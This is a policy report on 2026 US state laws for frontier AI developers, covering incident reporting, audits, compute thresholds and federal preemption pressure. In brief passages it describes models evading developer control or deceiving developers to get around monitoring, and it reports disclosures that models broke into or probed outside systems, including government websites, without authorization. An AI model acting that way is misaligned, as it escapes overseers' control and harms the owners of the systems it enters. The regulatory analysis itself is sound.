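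A store can help poorer customers without guessing who they are. New York's bill would allow discounts for broad groups whose members choose to identify themselves, such as veterans or older people. A discount for anyone who receives food assistance would probably qualify, as long as the store advertised it to the whole group and gave it to everyone eligible.

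## What do states require of the developers of the most powerful models?

State laws on frontier models address catastrophes that an AI model could cause or help someone cause, a harm that is so far hypothetical. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March. Illinois passed SB 315 in May, the only one of the three laws to fall within the period this report covers. It is also the first to require yearly audits by an outside body.

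### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states define the danger in almost identical words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

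Because the harm must come from one incident, a chatbot that encouraged 60 users in separate conversations to hurt themselves would probably not qualify. A model that only repeated weapons information available elsewhere would not qualify either. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

All three laws require large developers to publish how they will manage the dangers of their models, and then to follow what they published. None of the laws forbids a developer to release a model because it is too dangerous. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's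 *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### The duties the laws share

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. The strictest requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

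A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them may be able to run the model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

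Each company writes its own framework, and no state sets a maximum level of risk. A company could therefore lawfully weaken its framework as long as it published the change and a justification. But breaking a promise still in the framework is a violation, so the company's voluntary commitments become enforceable.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the model could escape the company's control during that time.

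California's act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) differ from the Illinois act mainly in their deadlines, penalties and dates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
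| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
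| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for those penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
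| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not face these fines for failing to do so.

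New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A company that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day. New York's office has the broadest power to add detail later. It can adopt regulations and consider requiring developers to report more information, such as what happened after an incident.

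### Which incidents companies must report

A "critical safety incident" can take four forms. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the second is loss of control of a model. Both count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception.

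If a developer learned in 2027 that its model had deceived it in this way, it would have 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report to California. A company that operates in all three states will probably work to the shorter deadline.

The definition is too narrow to cover some serious warning signs. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorization. In OpenAI's case, those systems included US and Australian government websites. None of the three laws would clearly require a report of such an event if nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was injured. Companies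 may report such events voluntarily, but incident reporting is mainly meant to warn the state before a catastrophe, so it makes little sense to require an injury before stolen weights must be reported.

### Protection for employees

Only the California and Illinois laws include special protection for employees who raise concerns. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

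California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee every month on what they are doing about the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

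California's act already requires this internal channel in nearly the same words as Illinois's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement. California's protection is stronger in one respect, because once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's act also lets a court order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

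These protections cover reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. They do not expressly cover public statements like that of Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, and warned on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Someone in a similar job also might not count as a covered employee. A new clause in Illinois's general whistleblower law goes further and will protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The clause does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it might cover a public post about a violation, but not a general warning that a company is acting irresponsibly.

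### How Illinois passed its act

Illinois SB 315, introduced in January 2025, passed the state Senate on May 21, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The legislature finished work on the bill in the last days of May. The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

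OpenAI supported the bill, although it is one of the few companies that the audit requirement is likely to cover. It described the strategy as "reverse federalism". Under this approach, several large states pass closely matching laws that amount to a national standard until Congress adopts one, whereas Congress normally sets the standard for states to follow. Matching laws benefit a company that must answer to several states, since one set of procedures can satisfy them all.

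New York rewrote much of its RAISE Act to match California's law. The version legislators first passed covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, drops the cost test. Other parts of the act still differ markedly from California's law, according to Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

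Illinois also used its law to influence any future federal standard. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois offers an exemption from its entire act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

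California was nearly the first state to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California and New York do require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a company could comply by explaining that it makes little use of them.

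Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The state does not license auditors or approve the company's choice.

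Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether a firm that also earned large consulting fees from the developer would be excluded. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a certain number of years, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to avoid a harsh report, as in financial auditing.

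The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the company published under the act. To protect trade secrets and security, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict taking notes or removing copies. Such limits are reasonable for files that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they could make the auditor's conclusions harder to check later.

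The audit checks whether the company complies with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. It doesn't directly test whether a model is safe. It also doesn't expressly cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The wording of a company's framework will therefore largely determine how useful its audit is. Suppose a company promises to test the final version of every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it tests only an early version of one model, the auditor should find this in the test records, report a material deviation and recommend a remedy. The attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its framework. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor would find it much harder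 to identify a deviation.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to implement the framework. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as security allows. Under the audit provisions, the state is entitled only to the redacted copy, although the attorney general could presumably seek the full report in an investigation. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

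The act requires a company to hire an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the report. A company that hires one late in 2028 might not publish its first results until 2029.

A company that skips an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first-violation maximum is no more than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the requirement covers. A published report of serious failings could cost a company more than either fine through lost customers and lawsuits, so some might prefer to skip the audit and pay.

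A bill before the New York State Senate would add yearly third-party verification to the RAISE Act. The verifier would check whether the company's redactions were justified, which the Illinois act does not expressly require. The verifier would also identify where a framework needed more clarity and detail, which would help with vague promises such as "appropriate testing".

### California's approved evaluators

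In late August 2026, California's legislature passed two bills that address the quality of auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The Senate gave SB 813 final approval by 37 votes to 0 on August 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it and its companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and approval criteria. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example over misleading reports or weak cybersecurity. State officials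 have since ordered an earlier timetable, so the state may approve IVOs sooner than the statute requires.

The act expressly lets companies operate without an IVO, and the California State Senate's announcement describes the framework as voluntary. Designating an IVO doesn't mean the state endorses any AI model. A company might still hire an IVO to reassure customers, or because an audit could help it in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognized standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

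An earlier version of SB 813, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state AI safety commission. The final act gives the work to an existing agency. GovBuddy's summary of the bill still describes the commission, though the text below it doesn't mention one.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry covers AI auditors in general, while SB 813 identifies those with particular expertise in AI risk. Some of these auditors could be hired for the child-safety audits of chatbots that California requires under SB 1119.

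Other states have done less. Virginia's study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible was due by November 1, 2026, according to the legislative tracker PRIA. Connecticut's SB 5 protects whistleblowers at frontier model companies, but summaries disagree about whether it requires anything more of these companies. It is also unclear whether the law establishes a pilot program for IVOs. It is safest to count SB 5 as a whistleblower law rather than a fourth version of California's act.

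### Are there standards and auditors for the job?

Opponents of the Illinois audits argued that there was no agreed standard for a good audit. In committee, Senator John Curran objected that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from doing the audit, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Legislators then added the rules on competence and confidentiality, after requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They also postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028. Even after these changes, the technology trade association TechNet warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

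The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Accounting firms know how to examine records and internal controls, but they may not know whether a test for biological weapons risk is any good. Specialists can judge the test but may have little experience of formal audits. The act lets an auditor contract with outside experts, so the two kinds of firm can work together.

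Much of an Illinois audit also requires no new science. An auditor can check whether a company published its framework, explained its changes within 30 days and ran the tests it had promised. Deciding whether the company has "substantially complied" with a vague commitment is subjective, and TechNet is right that two competent auditors could disagree about it. Generally accepted standards for examining a company's controls don't cover how to measure a model's ability to evade human control.

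Auditors' independence may be a bigger problem than their supply. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so Illinois will require only a few audits each year. Demand may grow, because the leading companies also promised to use external auditors in a voluntary accord with the White House in September. But with so few clients, a specialist firm could lose much of its income by offending one of them. California's criteria for IVOs address this problem by requiring the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an evaluator's judgment.

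Illinois could use those criteria to strengthen its own system. Under the current act, a California designation would be good evidence of an auditor's competence, but a company could still choose an auditor without one. The faster timetable is particularly useful to Illinois because SB 813's original deadline falls on the day the Illinois audits begin, too late to guide the first choice of auditors. The lack of settled standards is a good reason to treat the first reports cautiously, but waiting for complete agreement could postpone audits indefinitely, because auditing standards usually develop through practice.

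### Powerful models below the threshold

More seriously, the computation threshold can miss some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

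The consequence is the same in each state, because the thresholds are identical:

| Law | Threshold | A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Not a frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Not a frontier model |

The laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. Kaplan's figures might not include every operation the laws count. If they do, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside all three definitions.

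Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since training a single model above the threshold is enough, and "most" does not rule out one or more such models. Its revenue is far above $500 million. But the main duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. For a model below the threshold, a large developer does not have to publish a transparency report, apply its legally required framework, or report a critical safety incident. The Illinois audit would not have to cover that model either, however capable it was.

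California's whistleblower rules are an exception because they refer to "foundation models", a broader category with no computation threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Illinois's equivalent rules use the narrower term "frontier model".

Legislators had some good reasons to choose computation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can measure a model's capabilities only afterwards. With a fixed number, smaller companies also don't have to prove that their models are harmless. But the number doesn't change as training methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a dangerous ability each year, a model that required 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would require only 5 × 10^25 in 2027, which would take it from above the threshold to below it.

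Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the laws cover. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models had typically been too high. Someone relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that a model was covered. Developers know how much computation they used, but none of the three laws expressly requires them to publish the figure for models they consider exempt.

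In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, but they did not address the possibility that frontier models might fall below the computation threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have covered some models below that threshold and let the attorney general use regulations to adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed both provisions to answer objections to the bill.

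The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but better algorithms would eventually let capable models fall below it too. A test based on capabilities would track the danger more closely, but it would need agreed measurements, and a developer might not know its duties until it had trained the model.

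States could combine the two approaches by keeping the computation threshold to identify frontier developers, then applying those developers' duties to every model of theirs that is about as capable as their best one. This would cover a large company's powerful model even if it was trained with less computation, without burdening every small developer. It would miss a company that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so states would also need a way to cover newcomers that build frontier models with less computation.

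By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a definition fits the actual frontier, whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify that it is covered. Kaplan's statement is strong evidence that the current threshold doesn't fit the frontier and that outsiders can't verify which companies it covers. However, the department can only make recommendations, and changing the threshold would take a new law.

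## How did federal pressure affect what the states passed?

Federal pressure probably stopped or weakened some state AI bills in 2026, but the available figures show little effect on how many states passed AI laws. The pressure may also have encouraged states to pass laws on children and data centers, two subjects that the Trump administration had said it would leave to them, though most of the shift toward those subjects has other causes.

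### The executive order

The Senate's 99-to-1 vote in July 2025 ended an attempt to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but supporters soon revived the idea. Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in November to oppose a federal ban on state AI regulation, stressing AI's risks to children.

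President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold part of those states' funding from BEAD, a $42 billion program to expand broadband internet.

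Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had such a law might have to sign an agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

The order also called for a legislative recommendation to Congress. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI data centers, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but the order did not protect these laws from the task force or the broadband condition. Levy reported that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but this assurance was not legally binding.

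### Why the order cannot void a state law

Federal law can preempt state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and the president's signature alone does not give it the force to preempt state law. A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy organization EPIC, wrote days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

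The administration therefore has to persuade a court that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or a valid regulation. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that even being on the Commerce Department's list would not invalidate a law. Companies would still have to comply until a court granted an injunction, which could take months or years.

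The attorney general's memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), names two main legal grounds for challenging state laws: that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations preempt them. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the court did not consider effects outside California enough to invalidate the law. The preemption argument is weak because there are few federal regulations on AI for state laws to conflict with.

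The threat to withhold broadband money also has legal limits. Congress created BEAD, and the executive branch generally cannot add conditions to the program that Congress did not authorize. The order denies money to states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

### Missed deadlines and two court cases

| Step in the order | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Create the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
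| List "onerous" state AI laws (Commerce) | March 11, 2026 | No list known |
| Set conditions for the remaining BEAD money (Commerce) | March 11, 2026 | No AI condition known to be in force |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws (Federal Trade Commission) | March 11, 2026 | Draft published for comment on July 1 |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI models (Federal Communications Commission) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not due until the list appears |
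| Recommend legislation to Congress | None | Published on March 20 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had missed all three March deadlines. In its later draft, the FTC argued that federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted, but Colorado had replaced the act by then. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

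The order threatened to withhold BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states had paid to build networks. But the Commerce Department had not released this money to any state, so it could hardly punish particular states by withholding it. About $21 billion remained in the program. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that states would keep the non-deployment funds (Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*). In March, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which of them might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). At the end of June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

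State officials still could not spend their BEAD non-deployment funds on September 1, according to *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (Pope, 2026). That week, NTIA directed some of the money to homes and businesses without service but said more guidance would not come right away, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026). On September 30, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance. Both California and a state without any AI laws were waiting, and no state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law.

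The Justice Department has supported xAI in two court cases. In April it joined the company's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act. In August it filed a statement of interest in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the federal government give its view without becoming a party. A law against fake sexual images protects consumers and, in many cases, children, so the Minnesota filing gave states little reason to rely on the White House's assurance.

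No court has adopted the department's arguments in either case. Colorado's legislature replaced its act before the court decided anything, and the appeals court that blocked Minnesota's ban in October gave no reasons. The task force is not known to have started any lawsuits itself. In November the department created another AI task force, but that one coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

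### What Congress considered

In its March 20 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt state laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, the framework also covered child safety, copyright and liability protections, and the administration wanted a law by the end of the year. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a plan.

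On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. An AI safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Levy found that key Republicans also criticized it.

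Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws.

Some federal bills would preempt state law on a single subject. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated August 3, includes the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act. That bill would create a right to control digital copies of one's voice and likeness, and would displace state laws on such copies unless the right to sue already existed on January 2, 2025. It could override newer laws such as Hawaii's July 2026 rule on deepfakes in advertisements. The House had passed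 the KIDS Act, which includes disclosure rules for chatbots used by minors, but the Senate had not. The only enacted law on Steptoe's list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said Congress was likely to pass at most a weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the November elections. From May to August, then, state legislators had no new federal statute to stop them, though they had good reason to wonder whether one was coming.

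### Did fewer states pass AI laws?

Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, so federal pressure might have discouraged some states from passing them. If it did, the effect should be strongest in Republican states, where the White House has the most influence, and in states with a lot of broadband money to lose.

Brennen reported party shares of 61 percent for Republican trifectas and 69 percent for Democratic ones, which correspond to 14 of 23 states and 11 of 16. The gap would have disappeared if only two more Republican states had acted.

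The legislative calendar explains the gap as well as politics does. Texas, Montana and North Dakota, all Republican trifectas, held no regular legislative session in 2026. Excluding them, 14 of 20 Republican trifectas (70 percent) had acted. The remaining four of the 29 states that acted must have had divided governments, so only four of the 11 divided states had acted. Disagreement between governors and legislatures may have held back more bills than the executive order did, although some of these states were still in session.

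In Brennen's figures, states with a new AI law had an average BEAD broadband allocation of $742.2 million, compared with $920.9 million for states without one, which seems to support the pressure hypothesis. But the gap is partly due to California, which had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026 and has one of the largest allocations, about $1.86 billion. When California is counted among the states that had acted, their average is $779.6 million and the average for the rest is $873.7 million. Brennen's article reverses these two figures, but adding California's allocation to the 29 states' total gives an average of $779.6 million.

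| Comparison | Average BEAD allocation, states with a new AI law | Average BEAD allocation, states without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of July 1 | $742.2 million (29 states) | $920.9 million (21 states) | $178.7 million |
| After moving California | $779.6 million (30 states) | $873.7 million (20 states) | $94.1 million |
| After also removing the four states without a regular session | $779.6 million (30 states) | About $812 million (16 states) | About $32 million |

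Moving one state to the other group closes nearly half the funding gap between the two groups. Texas, which has the largest allocation at about $3.3 billion, accounts for most of the rest. Excluding the states that could not legislate, the two groups have almost the same amount of money.

Total allocations are also an imperfect measure of the threat, because the order put only non-deployment funds at risk. A state that spent nearly all its allocation on construction had little to lose. A better test would compare each state's non-deployment funds with what its legislature did, and check whether Republican states had become less active since 2025 than Democratic ones. Brennen does not give the 2025 shares by party.

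Federal pressure may still have affected particular bills in ways these averages don't show. In February 2026, the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection. The bill did not become law. Axios described White House calls to legislators in Republican states as an ad hoc substitute for a federal policy. Such a call can affect one bill without reducing the number of states that pass AI laws, because a state that drops its frontier model bill may still pass a law on chatbots.

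The order does not appear to have discouraged legislators from proposing AI laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that they had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that some came from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor of Illinois's frontier model act, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent".

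### Did states turn to the subjects the order excepted?

Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced the content of the laws more than their number. The order signaled that laws on child safety and data centers were less likely to attract a federal challenge, and states were active on both subjects in 2026. Republican states passed eight of the 14 new chatbot laws.

A Republican legislator who wanted to regulate AI without opposing the president could reasonably have chosen a chatbot bill for this reason. But Democratic states moved in the same direction and had much less reason to care about the president's preferences, so something that affected both parties better explains most of the increase.

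The data center laws also only partly fit the hypothesis. Their number barely rose, and although their content changed more, higher electricity bills would have given legislators a reason to act regardless of the order.

States also passed laws on subjects that the order did not exempt: health insurers, pricing and professional licensing. Brennen groups these laws under consumer protection, which the White House's later assurance covered in general terms, so they do not clearly contradict the hypothesis. Illinois's SB 315 clearly contradicts it, because the law regulates frontier developers, the companies that the administration most wanted to free from state rules, and passed with support from nearly every Republican in the legislature.

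Laws on state governments' own use of AI would provide a clearer test, because the order exempted them too and they attract much less public attention than laws on chatbots or data centers. If legislators were following the list of exceptions, these laws should also have become more common. Brennen does not report a count of them.

### Other reasons for the shift

Governors had turned against broad bills before the order, with vetoes in California and Virginia. Their opposition explains the retreat from broad laws well, because its timing fits and it affected Democratic states most.

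The deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots best explain why states chose to legislate on chatbots. The families' lawsuits and the first two state laws came before the order. Weaver and Cease note that 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies in December 2025 to demand safety tests and warnings for their chatbots. The demand shows that state officials of both parties already saw chatbots as a priority.

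Public opinion also favored regulation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This support helps explain why bills passed almost unanimously, but not why a state chose to regulate chatbots rather than hiring software.

States passed similar laws quickly in large part because they copied one another. Brennen notes that most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on those of California and New York, and Illinois took most of its frontier model act from the same two states. Once one state has a workable text, another can pass a version of it within a single session. Bills with sponsors from both parties made up 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026, so Republicans and Democrats mostly passed similar laws separately.

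Industry lobbying is the hardest influence to separate from federal pressure, because the White House and many technology companies wanted the same bills weakened. For example, businesses and the Justice Department both opposed Colorado's 2024 act, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its replacement.

The order therefore probably mattered most in close cases, mainly in Republican states. Even without it, the vetoes, lawsuits and earlier state laws would have moved legislators toward narrow bills on chatbots.

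### Campaign money and the November elections

Technology companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. The political committee Leading the Future supports candidates who favor a national AI policy over separate state rules. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and raised about $125 million that year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up separate committees for state elections.

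The AI industry did not have a single position on state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315 while its president was funding the opposing group, Leading the Future.

We found no complete tally of how Leading the Future's candidates did in 2026. Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret, since political committees often support candidates who would have won anyway. The threat of a well-funded opponent could also influence legislators who never faced one.

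Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, too late to affect what states passed by August 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the result was not a verdict on state AI laws, because AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. But the result makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely, and it coincided with a change in the leading bill. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Federal law would then override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force.

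If the federal floor required developers to report serious incidents within seven days, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. A state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident would be harder to judge, since it would protect the public better in one respect and worse in another. Congress would have to say who decides such cases, or leave them to the courts. Trump could also veto a bill that preserved more state laws than he wanted.

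### One national standard or state rules?

In the executive order, the administration argues for a single standard. It says that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. It also argues that laws like Colorado's 2024 act could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results, and that heavy regulation would weaken the United States in its competition with foreign rivals.

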